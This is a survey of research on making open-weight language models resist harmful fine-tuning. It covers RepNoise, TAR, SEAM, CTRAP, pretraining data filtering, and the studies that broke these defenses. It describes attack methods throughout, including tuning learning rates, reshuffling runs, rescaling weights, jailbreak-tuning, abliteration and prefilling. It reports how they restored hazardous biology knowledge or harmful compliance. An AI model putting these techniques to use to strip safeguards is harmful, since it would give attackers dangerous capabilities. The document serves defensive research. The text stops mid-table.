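2. Build a disturbance for each layer that points along its gradient: εₗ = ρgₗ/‖g‖. Here ‖g‖ is the combined length of all the layers' gradients, and ρ is the total size of the disturbance, which the defender chooses.
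3. Run the same batch again, add the disturbances to the layers' outputs, and calculate the loss.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce that loss, and move on to the next batch.

Step 2 finds the worst case, at least approximately. A small disturbance raises the loss by about the sum of the products εₗ · gₗ, and for a fixed total size, that sum is largest when the disturbance points in the same direction as the gradient. Running every batch twice roughly doubles the training time.

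Vaccine assumes that the attacker is a dishonest customer of a fine-tuning service. A disturbance bounded by ρ is a reasonable assumption in that case, since the provider decides how long and how hard to train. But someone who has the weights can push the drift past ρ.

### Turning harmful representations into noise

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, assume a stronger attacker, who has the weights and whom the defender can no longer interrupt. Ordinary safety training, they argue, leaves the model's representations of harmful material intact and merely routes around them, so a little fine-tuning brings the behavior back. A representation here is the pattern of activity that a text produces inside the model. Their method, RepNoise, follows the information-removal template and tries to destroy these patterns. It minimizes

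loss on harmless text − β × loss on harmful answers + α × distance from noise.

The loss on harmless text keeps the model useful. The loss on harmful answers has a minus sign in front of it, so training drives it up. RepNoise calculates the distance from noise by comparing the activity that harmful text produces in each layer with random numbers drawn from a bell curve. If the two were indistinguishable, the activity would contain no information about the text. The attacker's fine-tuning would then have to rebuild the representations before it could use them.

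Rosati and colleagues found that without the noise term, the defended model became about as harmful as an undefended one under most of their attacks. The protection also disappeared when they left the first ten or so layers out of the defensive training, but leaving out a block of late layers made almost no difference.

Rosati and colleagues tested RepNoise against all four immunization conditions on Llama 2, a 7-billion-weight chat model from Meta. To test resistance, they fine-tuned the model on up to 10,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs at three learning rates and had a classifier score the harmfulness of its answers from 0 to 1. Harmfulness rose from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74 in the undefended model, but to no more than 0.13 in the defended one. For stability, scores on general benchmarks fell by at most two points. The defended model also learned five harmless writing tasks as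 well as the original did, so it met the trainability condition. The defense generalized only partly. It held when they left a category of harm, such as crime or violence, out of the defensive training and then attacked with it, but it did not carry over from harmful questions to toxic text, and a different set of harmful questions could break it. They acknowledge that stronger attacks succeed.

As a control, Rosati and colleagues ran the same attacks on a model with random weights, and after 10,000 examples its harmfulness score was between 0.82 and 0.86. By that measure, the defended model was a worse starting point for an attacker than random weights, which exceeds Henderson and colleagues' standard for task blocking. But the random model had only learned to imitate the harmful answers in the data, and text that a classifier rates as harmful may not help anyone do harm.

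### Simulating the attack

Tamirisa and colleagues also give the attacker the weights, but they set a budget of reasonable computation, for example 500 steps of fine-tuning. Their method, tampering attack resistance (TAR), uses the look-ahead template and adapts MLAC's rehearsals to large language models:

1. Give the model an ordinary safeguard, which need not resist tampering yet.
2. Choose an attack at random from a set, and fine-tune a copy of the model with it for 64 steps.
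3. Measure how safe the attacked copy is, and calculate which changes to its weights would make it safer.
4. Apply those changes to the original model rather than the copy. Tracing their effect back through all the steps of the attack would be impractical, so TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift of the weights.
5. In the same update, train on harmless text and keep the model's internal activity on that text close to what it was before.
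6. Repeat. The main experiments used 750 rounds.

The choice of safety measure in step 3 was crucial. MLAC drives up the attacker's own loss. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to make the loss explode in the first few steps of the attack, but it was low again in later steps. This is the same mistake as raising 8 to 800 in the toy example. They had more success with entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability over the possible next words. A model trained to have high entropy after an attack can only guess about the dangerous subject, and eventually this held throughout the simulated attack.

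TAR was tested on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, with multiple-choice questions about three dangerous subjects. The questions cover expert knowledge close to the hazardous material rather than the material itself, and random guessing scores 25%. The scores below for attacked models are averages over up to 26 fine-tuning attacks.

| Subject | Undefended model | TAR model after attacks | General knowledge, undefended | General knowledge, TAR before attacks |
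|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

The TAR results were the best evidence in 2024 that a safeguard could survive hundreds of steps of fine-tuning by someone with the weights. But TAR lowered general-knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 points, a large drop that is hard to reconcile with the stability condition. It also helped much less with preserving refusals than with restricting hazardous knowledge. After fine-tuning attacks, harmful prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% against the ordinary one. Tamirisa and colleagues also found that protection varied against attacks that used adapters.

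Booster is another, simpler look-ahead method. According to Zloczower and colleagues, it simulates a harmful training step and adds a penalty for the resulting drop in harmful loss, H(θ) − H(θ′). In the toy example, this penalty directly targets the percentage that each step removes, the quantity that matters most. Wang and colleagues say Booster protects against a customer who hides a few harmful examples in an otherwise benign dataset, a much weaker attacker than TAR assumes.

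Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CTRAP*, use the same template for self-destruction. They doubt that erasing harmful knowledge can work for long, because a language model's general ability to learn lets it pick the knowledge up again. In their own test, two erasing defenses, RepNoise among them, raised the initial loss without slowing its fall. CTRAP therefore targets the general ability. It calculates where a single harmful training step would take the weights:

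θ′ = θ − α∇H(θ).

The gradient ∇H(θ) is the direction in which the harmful loss rises fastest, so subtracting it moves the weights toward harm, and α is the size of the step. Training then adjusts θ so that the model behaves normally with weights θ, but with θ′, the weights after the step, it would answer any ordinary conversation by repeating one fixed word, such as "error". In principle, each further step in the harmful direction brings this collapse closer, while harmless fine-tuning does not trigger it because it moves the weights in other directions.

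Yi and colleagues designed CTRAP for providers that run the fine-tuning themselves. In their threat model, the attacker uploads a wholly or partly harmful dataset and can use the resulting model but cannot access its weights.

### Tying harmful learning to loss of ability

The coupling trap does not require a simulated attack. Its clearest example is SEAM, by Wang and colleagues, which assumes an attacker who has the weights and can tune the learning rate and the optimizer. Let h be the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and c the gradient of the loss on ordinary ones. A harmful training step of size η moves the weights by −ηh, which changes the ordinary loss by approximately −η(h · c). As the model learns harm, it gets better at ordinary tasks if the two gradients point in similar directions (h · c is positive) and worse if they point in opposing directions (h · c is negative). When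 both gradients have length 1 and the cosine of the angle between them is −0.5, each step lowers the harmful loss by about η and raises the ordinary loss by about η/2.

SEAM therefore trains the weights to push that cosine toward −1. Each round of training uses a batch of harmful answers, a batch of refusals to the same kind of prompt, and a batch of ordinary questions and answers, and combines three adjustments. The first raises the loss on the harmful answers, so that the attacker needs more training to undo it and damages the model more in the process. The second trains the model to refuse, because otherwise it loses its general ability before anyone attacks it. The third makes the gradients oppose each other and takes the most computation. Calculating it exactly would require second derivatives for billions of weights, so SEAM estimates it by changing the weights slightly and measuring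 how the gradients change.

Before any attack, the Llama 2 model defended with SEAM averaged 50.8% on general benchmarks, against 51.6% for the original. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned both models on 1,000 harmful examples. At the lowest learning rate, the defended model had a harmfulness score of 2.6% and a benchmark average of 47.9%, so it stayed mostly safe and capable. At the highest rate, its harmfulness score was zero and its benchmark average fell to 26.6%, close to guessing on some of the tests. Under the same attack, the undefended model reached 79.5% harmfulness and kept a benchmark average of 50.2%. When Wang and colleagues removed the gradient term from SEAM, attacks no longer damaged general ability, which is good evidence that the coupling causes the collapse.

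They also mixed harmful examples into ordinary data, as a dishonest customer might. When a fifth of the data was harmful, the defended model reached 9.5% harmfulness without losing ability, while the undefended one reached 76.6%.

But the coupling is trained into the released weights, and both gradients change as the weights change. An attacker might find a direction that lowers the loss on harmful data without raising the loss on ordinary data. Wang and colleagues tried a few adapted attacks, but they name attacks of this kind as a subject for future work. Self-degraded defense (SDD), which Zloczower and colleagues relate to SEAM in their survey, builds the coupling through data. It trains the model to answer harmful prompts with fluent but irrelevant text, in the hope that unlearning this habit will also damage the model's ability to follow instructions.

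### Self-destruction against a saved copy

Wang and colleagues report that once SEAM has ruined a model, the model is extremely hard to restore. That would matter a great deal if the attacker had only one copy, but anyone who has downloaded the model can go back to the original file and try other settings.

Self-destruction can still raise the attacker's cost by making most runs fail. Suppose a run costs $14, as in the inflated toy attack, and one in fifty combinations of settings gives a model that is both harmful and capable. An attacker who tries combinations at random will spend about $700 on average to find one. If only one in fifty thousand works, the average is $700,000. For a given cost per run, the average depends on the share of runs that work. Whether the collapse is irreversible doesn't affect it, because the attacker discards ruined copies anyway.

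If no training run within the attacker's budget works, restarting from the saved copy does not help, however often the attacker does it. A self-destruction defense can therefore be designed for a version of weak resistance with two thresholds. At no point within the budget may the model's harmfulness be above φ while its ability is above some minimum. Wang and colleagues use a test of this form. They count their model as compromised only if harmfulness exceeds 10% while the benchmark average stays above 30%, and none of the attacks they tried met both conditions. But they test the model at the end of each attack. An attacker can also save copies along the way, so the defense has to pass at every step, including those just before the model collapses.

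A customer who fine-tunes a model through an API has no copy of the original. If an attack makes the model collapse, the customer has paid for a collapsed model, while the provider still has the working one. The customer can pay for another job with different data, but the provider sets the training procedure and can see each attempt. CTRAP was built for this setting, where a failed attack wastes more than the customer's computing time.

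## The case for leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

Immunization usually starts with a model that has already learned what an attacker wants, which some researchers think is too late. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tested TAR and SEAM, two defenses that assume the attacker has the weights, against attacks that involve no fine-tuning. The attacks raised the success rate of harmful requests from under 10% to between 16% and 97%. The paper concludes that robust safety will require eliminating harmful knowledge instead of relying on refusals. The most direct way to eliminate it is pretraining filtering, in which the developer removes documents about a dangerous subject before the model trains on them.

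Filtering targets the sixth premise of the argument from control, that an attacker can make the released model harmful and capable through some series of changes within their means. Ordinary refusal training leaves the knowledge in the model, so a short series of changes is enough to uncover it. An attacker can still rewrite a filtered model's weights, but has to teach it the subject, which should take more data and more training.

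### A host without the receptor

A virus can enter a cell only by attaching to particular proteins on the cell's surface, called receptors. Most strains of HIV need CD4 and a second protein, usually CCR5. People who inherit two defective copies of the CCR5 gene lack that second protein and strongly resist the strains that need it, even if they have never encountered the virus.

A filtered model is like a person without CCR5, whose protection against HIV involves neither vaccination nor immune memory. Filtering works by preventing exposure, which makes it almost the opposite of the misinformation "vaccine" that exposes a model to labeled falsehoods.

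The protection people get from lacking a working CCR5 gene is also incomplete, since some HIV strains can use a different second receptor. But the comparison fails mainly because HIV cannot give its host a working CCR5 gene, while an attacker can fine-tune a model to add the missing knowledge. Control of training therefore still matters, and the case for filtering depends on how much training the attacker needs.

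### How Deep Ignorance filtered and attacked its models

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) aimed to build models that know little about biological threats. They worked with proxy knowledge, meaning facts from virology and related fields that are close to what a weapon-maker would need but fairly harmless on their own. They measured this knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public benchmark of 1,273 four-option multiple-choice questions.

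Their filter has two stages:

1. A keyword check looks for 6,178 scientific terms, which a language model had extracted from papers on the target subjects. A document with fewer than two of these terms stays in the training data. More than 90% of documents pass at this point.
2. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labeled documents, reads the rest and removes those it scores as likely to contain proxy knowledge.

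Running both filtering stages, the keyword check and the classifier, on all the data would add less than 1% to the computation of a training run. For their "strongly filtered" model, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword check flagged, which was 8.42% of the main pretraining set. For their "weakly filtered" model, they used the classifier only in a final phase of training on higher-quality text. They trained both models from scratch, along with an unfiltered control. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the individual weights) and was trained on 550 billion tokens, which took about 15,600 processor-hours. Developers have to choose filtering before they start this training, whereas they can add other defenses to a finished model.

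The benchmark is easy to game. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and three other language models all answered 405 of the questions correctly without seeing the question. O'Brien and colleagues set those 405 aside. On the remaining 868, the unfiltered model scored 43.2%, the strongly filtered one 34.7% and the weakly filtered one 33.9%, while guessing would score 25%. A gap of about nine points is smaller than the word "ignorance" suggests. But when the models had to judge each answer without seeing the others, the filtered ones did no better than chance. The filtered models showed no overall decline in general knowledge.

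For the main attack, the researchers fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of papers about the target subjects, over about 10,000 steps. The earlier tests they compared, all on models with at least a billion parameters, used at most 3,000 steps. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much training as models protected by circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal activity on dangerous subjects. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text also quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. The filtered models did recover the missing knowledge, but slowly. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, describe this recovery as taking up to 10,000 steps.

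O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching a model false biology, hoping that wrong beliefs would be harder to overwrite than gaps would be to fill. They found no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and in several tests the false documents raised the model's score on the real questions. They suspect that even wrong biology made the model familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

Filtering seems to work only for knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues attacked two smaller models from another research group, one of which had been trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests, and it was easier to manipulate with examples in the prompt. They argue this is because rudeness, or willingness to go along with a bad request, does not depend on precise facts from a small set of documents.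 Writing a phishing message doesn't either, so a developer could hardly filter out that ability without also filtering out ordinary business email.

### The same model after 126 steps

In February 2026, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, attacked the strongly filtered model again and got a very different result. They counted an attack as successful once the model scored above 60% on WMDP-Bio. At one learning rate, it had reached only 47.6% when training ended after 510 steps. At three times that rate, it passed 60% after about 126 steps on average. The two tests differed in nearly every respect:

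| | Deep Ignorance | February 2026 test |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's training data | 305 million tokens of scientific papers | About 1,020 of the benchmark's own questions |
| Questions used for scoring | 868, without the easily guessed ones | 255 held back from training, easily guessed ones included |
| Score before the attack | 34.7% | 40.8% |
| Standard for recovery | The unfiltered model's score | A fixed 60% |
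| Length of attack | About 10,000 steps | At most 510 steps |

The higher starting score gave the February attack a small advantage. The easily guessed questions make up nearly a third of the benchmark, and a model can improve on them by learning what right answers tend to look like, without learning any biology.

The 60% threshold makes the result more surprising, because even the unfiltered model scored only 52.8% on the full benchmark before any attack. An attacker who pushes the filtered model past 60% has therefore done more than restore what the filter removed. Training stopped the first time a score passed 60%, and a score based on 255 questions has a standard error of about three points, so chance may have ended some runs early. That could save an attacker some steps, but it couldn't save thousands.

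The learning rate matters. If February's test had used only the lower rate, it would have looked like a success for filtering. O'Brien and colleagues used a rate between the two, which may have been too low. But they also trained for about 80 times as many steps as the February attack needed, so the rate alone probably doesn't explain their result.

The training data probably explains more. Each February step used six questions, so 126 steps cover about 756, less than one pass through the set. Questions with marked answers are far more concentrated than whole papers, and they come from the same source as the test. General exam practice isn't enough to explain the result, because scores on the harder biology questions rose by only two points when O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on almost 99,000 exam-style documents about other subjects. Much of the gain could still come from patterns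 specific to this benchmark or from facts that several of its questions share.

It is unclear how much of that 60% is biology. The February test had no unfiltered version of the same model as a control. It used an undefended Llama model for comparison, which needed only 10 steps at the higher rate. By that standard, filtering did slow the attack, and by more than any other existing defense tested at that rate. But the two studies report very different starting scores for Llama. The February table gives 48.2%, whereas O'Brien and colleagues report 72.4% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the full benchmark. Their starting scores for the filtered model are within a point of each other. Settling the question would require training the filtered and unfiltered models on both papers and questions, with the same range of settings.

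### What the absence of information can guarantee

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues supplied part of that comparison in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (October 2026). They mainly asked a theoretical question, whether a developer's proof that a released model contains no harmful information would guarantee a slow recovery.

Recovery time here means the number of training updates an attack needs to bring the harmful loss down to a chosen threshold. A certificate is a lower limit on that number that is calculated from a property of the released model and holds for every attack in an agreed family. The property used here is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another and is zero when the two are independent. Removing an entire harmful dataset before pretraining brings the mutual information between that dataset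 and the weights to zero, provided that the remaining data was drawn independently of it. Unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge after training, aims for zero mutual information between the correct answers and the model's internal representations.

Their main result is that neither quantity can support a useful certificate, even at exactly zero. The proof is a model with a single relevant weight, *a*. The input X is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the harmful task is to repeat it. The model outputs *a*X, and the developer releases it with *a* = 0. It then outputs zero whatever the input, which reveals nothing about the right answer, and it has never trained on the harmful task. The attacker's loss is

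½(*a* − 1)².

At *a* = 0 the slope of this loss is −1, so one training step of size 1 moves *a* to 1, where the model does the task perfectly. A certificate that depends only on mutual information therefore can't guarantee that learning the task will take more than one step.

The example is deliberately trivial. It shows that no universal guarantee of this kind exists, but not how long a real filtered model takes to recover. A second part of the argument applies more directly to real models. Suppose a model's output depends on the product of two weights, *u* and *v*. The pairs (1, 1) and (8, ⅛) have the same product, so they give the same model. But gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the other, so for a small step, the product changes at a rate proportional to *u*² + *v*². That is 2 for the first pair and about 64 for the second, so the second model learns about 32 times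 as fast, at least initially, although it contains the same information. Language models contain products of this kind, and an attacker can rescale them before training with very little effort.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues tried this on the Deep Ignorance models. They trained on 1,173 of the benchmark's questions for 293 steps and kept 100 back for testing. The scores are averages over three runs:

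| Model | Training questions | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Strongly filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Strongly filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Before any rescaling, the filtered model ended almost 15 points below the unfiltered one on the held-back questions, so filtering made a difference even when the attacker trained on the benchmark itself. Rescaling the filtered model removed the gap on the training questions and more than half of it on the held-back ones. Slowing the unfiltered model made it look about as resistant as the filtered one, although its training data included all the dangerous documents.

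Rosati, Carbo and colleagues say at one point that the resistance found in *Deep Ignorance* is simply an artifact of how the weights are scaled. Their results don't support so strong a claim. A six-point gap remains after rescaling, though it could be noise because the test had only 100 questions. They report no run in which they sped up the unfiltered model, even though by their own reasoning a fair comparison would put both models at their fastest. The attacks also used plain gradient descent, and the algebra of rescaling does not carry over directly to optimizers that adjust their own step sizes. Elsewhere in the paper, they more carefully call the result a limit on certification, not on the usefulness of filtering.

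In one of their smaller experiments, they trained BERT-Tiny, a very small pretrained language model, to tell world news from business news. A copy without this training learned the task in about 75 steps, while a model with random weights still had not learned it after 1,000. Sorting news is far easier than virology, but the comparison illustrates why withholding a subject doesn't make a model bad at learning it, because filtering leaves most of the general pretraining in place.

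### An attacker who supplies the missing knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many, since anyone equipped to run 100 can run more for little extra money. They expect good training data to be harder to obtain. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to produce, and dangerous material should be harder to assemble than this fairly harmless substitute. How much dangerous material an attacker would need is unknown.

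The obstacle largely disappears when the missing data is public. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models of up to 3 billion parameters without viral proteins. Protein models learn from amino-acid sequences instead of text, and biologists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored almost all the lost performance for less than $80 of processor time in the most expensive case, though the cost rose with model size.

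Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found a similar result with medical text. In *DETER*, they filtered medical documents out of the pretraining data of a model with about a billion parameters. After fine-tuning on roughly 100,000 tokens of medical papers, about the length of a short novel, the model predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. The Deep Ignorance attack used about 3,000 times as much text. However, the two studies used different measures, and a model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style before it learns many facts.

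Glarou and Jaggi's method adds suppression to filtering. At regular intervals during pretraining, they take a training step that makes the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. Recovering the removed knowledge then took about 2.1 million tokens, 20 times as many as with filtering alone. Suppression only tripled the number of tokens needed in their smallest model, so the method may be more useful in larger models, but 2.1 million tokens is still a small dataset.

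An attacker can also put the missing information in the prompt, without changing the weights. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract with each question. Adding circuit breaking to filtering prevented this, but no defense they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplying the abstract. They point out that a person who can find the right paper can read it without a model's help. Their test can't measure how much a model would add, because they designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who has the abstract. A model that could combine many papers into a working plan would be more dangerous, but these 6.9-billion-parameter models were not built to do that.

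### Knowledge that science also needs

The keyword list in *Deep Ignorance* includes "memory B cells", "inactivated vaccine" and "bioinformatics". The strong filter excludes any document that contains at least two terms from the list, so the model may never see a textbook chapter on how vaccines work. In one test, the list caught 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but 56% of the documents it flagged were false positives. The classifier is meant to keep those false positives in the training data.

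O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering had little effect on high-school and college biology questions, but such questions are a weak test of what a working virologist would lose. Glarou and Jaggi found more damage to a subject close to the filtered one. In their largest model, filtering out medicine raised the loss by 1.27 on medical questions and by 0.44 on biology questions, while the loss on general subjects barely changed. Filtering individual words, a finer method, suppressed medicine more but raised the biology loss by 1.01.

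Better filters might reduce this damage, but they cannot separate uses that depend on the same facts. Maiwald and colleagues separated viral from non-viral proteins almost cleanly, but filtering markedly worsened their largest model's predictions about mutations in viral proteins, and vaccine designers need those predictions too.

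## Whether resistance lasts when the attacker chooses the training

The RepNoise and TAR papers report that their defended models withstood long fine-tuning attacks. But the developers chose those attacks themselves, and a real attacker could choose others. Since late 2024, several groups have attacked defended models with changes that anyone who downloads a model could make.

### Running the published attacks again

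Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, first tested a small change to the published attack on RepNoise. That attack fed the model its harmful examples in a fixed order, so it gave the same result every time. Qi and colleagues kept the model, code and settings the same, but shuffled the examples and ran the attack five times. At the two higher learning rates, the worst of the five runs left the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended one. The published figures fell within the range of the new runs, so the original report was accurate, but it was based on a single ordering of the data.

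TAR had the same problem. Qi and colleagues repeated three of the published attacks on its biosecurity safeguard. In the original tests, two of these had failed completely and one had brought the model's score on the biology benchmark WMDP-Bio back to about 45%. An attacker who can repeat an attack needs only one run to succeed, and when Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, all three raised the score above 60% at least once, close to the model's score before TAR.

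Other small changes made the attacks more reliable. Replacing the original training code with a standard public library made the RepNoise model as vulnerable as an undefended one. Against TAR, a gentler start to the training made the attack succeed consistently. The TAR model's gradients were enormous in the first few steps, which probably disrupted the weights and made the attack fail. TAR's switch to an entropy measure had apparently not fully fixed this early instability. Even training on the material that TAR is supposed to preserve, rather than the material it suppresses, restored most of the score.

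Without mounting any attack, Qi and colleagues found that the first TAR model the developers released still had much of the knowledge that had supposedly been removed. The model scored about 25% on WMDP-Bio, the level of guessing, when it received the bare questions. When they put the same questions in the model's normal chat format and took the answers from its full replies, the score rose above 45%. The developers had meanwhile released a corrected version without this flaw, but it often produced gibberish in reply to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" Both versions scored under 5% on grade-school mathematics, down from 74.4% for the original model, and both complied with more harmful requests of other kinds than the original did.

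These results cover the released versions of two defenses, and Qi and colleagues accept that such methods may still make attacks harder in some cases. They object mainly to broad claims. They point to the ratings for household safes, where "TL-15" means a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. Developers of a defense for model weights could make a similarly limited claim, but they would have to test the defense against every tool the claim covers.

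### Continuing the attack for 3,375 steps

Zloczower and colleagues tested whether a well-built defense that works against a particular attack still works if the attacker keeps training. They held the attack's data and method fixed and measured the model repeatedly as training continued.

The researchers built six defenses: Vaccine, Booster, CTRAP, SDD, VAA and SAM-unlearning. The last two belong to the robust-basin template. VAA gives extra weight to the safety examples that a model forgets most easily, and SAM-unlearning trains a model to unlearn harmful answers in a way that survives small changes to the weights. They applied each defense to four chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights, from the Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Zephyr families, and attacked each defended model at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. In each run, they trained an adapter on 9,000 harmful questions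 and answers for three passes, or 3,375 steps.

At 21 points during training, the researchers tested the model on 1,000 harmful prompts that were not in the training data. A grading model scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how useful it would be to someone with a harmful purpose. The researchers also measured general ability with 600 multiple-choice questions and ran the same attacks on undefended models for comparison.

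Harmfulness rose in all 72 runs, by 0.372 on average. Comparison with the undefended models is better evidence than the rise in every run, because any increase counts (the smallest was 0.022) and many of the models started near zero. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527 after three passes through the data, and the undefended one ended at 0.528, so the defenses made practically no difference. The defenses often didn't delay the rise much either. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass, over the same stretch of training as in the undefended model.

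The attack sometimes made the model more capable. Llama 2 with Vaccine went from a harmfulness of 0.013 to 0.393 at the highest rate, while its ability score rose from 45.1% to 53.7%. Zephyr with CTRAP reached a harmfulness of 0.521 and did not collapse, losing only about seven points of ability.

VAA on Zephyr was the one clear exception, with harmfulness no higher than 0.069 at any learning rate. But the defended model scored 42.5% on the ability test before the attack, compared with 66.4% for ordinary Zephyr, and that score fell to 37.8% by the end of the attack at the highest learning rate. Few developers would give up that much ability for a safeguard. On Qwen3, VAA behaved more like a self-destruction defense. At the highest rate, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, while ability dropped to about the level of guessing.

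Zloczower and colleagues ran each combination only once, which is a real weakness given the RepNoise result. It probably makes the defenses look stronger than they are, because an attacker could repeat a failed run with the data in a different order. The study also used one dataset and one training objective, and it used the same ability questions to choose some of the defenses' settings and later to judge the defenses. The attacks lasted only three passes, so VAA on Zephyr might still fail in a longer one. The study did not test the information-removal template, to which RepNoise belongs, nor did it test TAR or SEAM, two of the best-known defenses.

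The experiment is also poorly suited to measuring how little training an attack needs. The learning rate rose slowly over the first 337 steps, on a schedule planned for the full run. An attacker who planned a short run would probably get further in the first hundred steps than these attacks did.

### How much the learning rate matters

Rosati and colleagues measured short attacks in the February 2026 study in which they broke a filtered model in 126 steps. They compared ten defenses at five learning rates and counted the steps until the model scored above 60% on WMDP-Bio. The table gives the average step counts for TAR, RepNoise and an undefended Llama 3.1 model.

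| Learning rate | TAR | RepNoise | Undefended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest tested | Not reached in 510 steps | Not reached in 510 steps | 93 |
| 5 times as high | 126 | 40 | 30 |
| 8 times | 76 | 30 | 20 |
| 10 times | 66 | 30 | 20 |
| 30 times | 66 | 33 | 10 |

An attacker would use whichever rate works fastest. At their fastest, the attacks took 66 steps against TAR, 30 against RepNoise and 10 against the undefended model, so TAR multiplied the number of steps by less than seven and RepNoise by three. TAR looks very strong at the lowest rate, where its score rose from 29.0% to just 30.7% in 510 steps. Of the other eight defenses, all but the filtered model failed within 50 steps at the rate where each was weakest.

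These multipliers are rough. The undefended model began at 48.2%, so it had much less to learn than the TAR model. The researchers also seem to have checked the score only every ten steps, so the undefended model may have needed fewer than ten. The attacks again trained on the benchmark's own questions, so some of the gain may not reflect greater knowledge of biology. TAR and RepNoise still fail as lasting defenses, but "seven times" can't be taken as a measure of how much longer a real weapons project would take.

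### Searching for the best attack

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) automates the attacker's choice of settings. It cites Casper and colleagues' observation that papers on new defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, whereas outside testers have found resistance to several hundred at most. One reason is that researchers test their own defenses against different attacks with different measures. *TamperBench* runs the same attacks on every model. For each pairing of a model and an attack, it tries 40 combinations of settings and keeps the most harmful result that lowers the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by no more than a tenth.

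The main comparison covers 21 models with up to 8 billion weights, from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families. Five are versions of one Llama 3 model to which developers had added defenses, including TAR and two forms of circuit breaking. Of the nine attacks, six fine-tune the model on harmful data, and two fine-tune it on harmless data to test whether ordinary use weakens its safeguards. The ninth disturbs the model's internal activity while it runs, without changing the weights.

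All 21 models failed against at least one attack, with a worst-case harmfulness score above 0.74 out of 1. A form of jailbreak-tuning, which trains the model on harmful examples that also contain a jailbreak (wording that gets around refusals), produced the highest score in 14 of the 21 models and averaged 0.84. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning was almost as effective, averaging 0.82 when it changed all the weights and 0.81 with adapters. The other three harmful fine-tuning attacks averaged between 0.76 and 0.79. An attacker therefore gains little by using more complex methods, or by changing all the weights instead of using an adapter. The attack on internal activity did much less damage to the larger models.

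TAR was the only one of the five built-in defenses to noticeably change the worst-case score, lowering it by 0.12. But before any attack, the TAR model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, against 45% for the undefended model. Eight points of that gap come from not following the required answer format, and the rest from wrong answers. The rule lets an attack lower each model's score by at most a tenth of that model's own starting score, so an attack on TAR could count as a success and still leave a very weak model. TAR's worst-case score may therefore overstate the practical danger of the attacked model.

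Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defenses and applied each to three models with 8 billion weights. On Qwen3 and the chat version of Llama 3, models protected by four of the defenses, including Booster and SDD, averaged within 0.04 of the undefended model under harmful attacks. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on the chat version of Llama 3 but had no effect on the other two models. Two other defenses badly damaged the Llama models' general ability without stopping the attacks.

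These first tests used each defense's published settings, which might not suit a new model. Hossain and colleagues therefore searched for better settings for Booster and a version of TAR, using a weak attack of at most 64 steps in which only 2% of the training examples were harmful. Tuning helped considerably in some cases. With Booster on Qwen3, for example, it reduced harmfulness after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07. But under a full-strength adapter attack, harmfulness reached at least 0.82 with every version of both defenses. Booster works roughly as its developers intended against a dishonest customer, but someone who has the weights can train on as many harmful examples as they like.

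TamperBench does not directly measure how much compute an attack takes. It reports the best of 40 attempts, so a defense that made 39 of them fail would score no better than one that made none fail, even though it might force the attacker to use many times more compute. This limitation matters most for self-destruction defenses, although 40 short runs on a model of this size are not a serious obstacle.

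TamperBench also includes no defended models with more than 8 billion weights, so we can only guess how these defenses would behave in a model as large as gpt-oss-120b. Larger models evidently aren't safer by default. In smaller trials with undefended models, an attack using 64 harmful examples raised Llama 3's harmfulness score to 0.93 in the 70-billion-weight version, compared with 0.83 in the 8-billion-weight version.

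### Tampering without training

Nearly all of these attackers train the model, and the defenses are designed on that assumption, but someone who holds the weights can attack the model without training it. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* tested SEAM and TAR against abliteration, which edits the part of a model that controls refusal, and prefilling, in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer. On a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights, prefilling alone raised the share of successful harmful requests by less than ten percentage points, while abliteration raised it by far more.

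| Set of harmful requests | Ordinary refusal training | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
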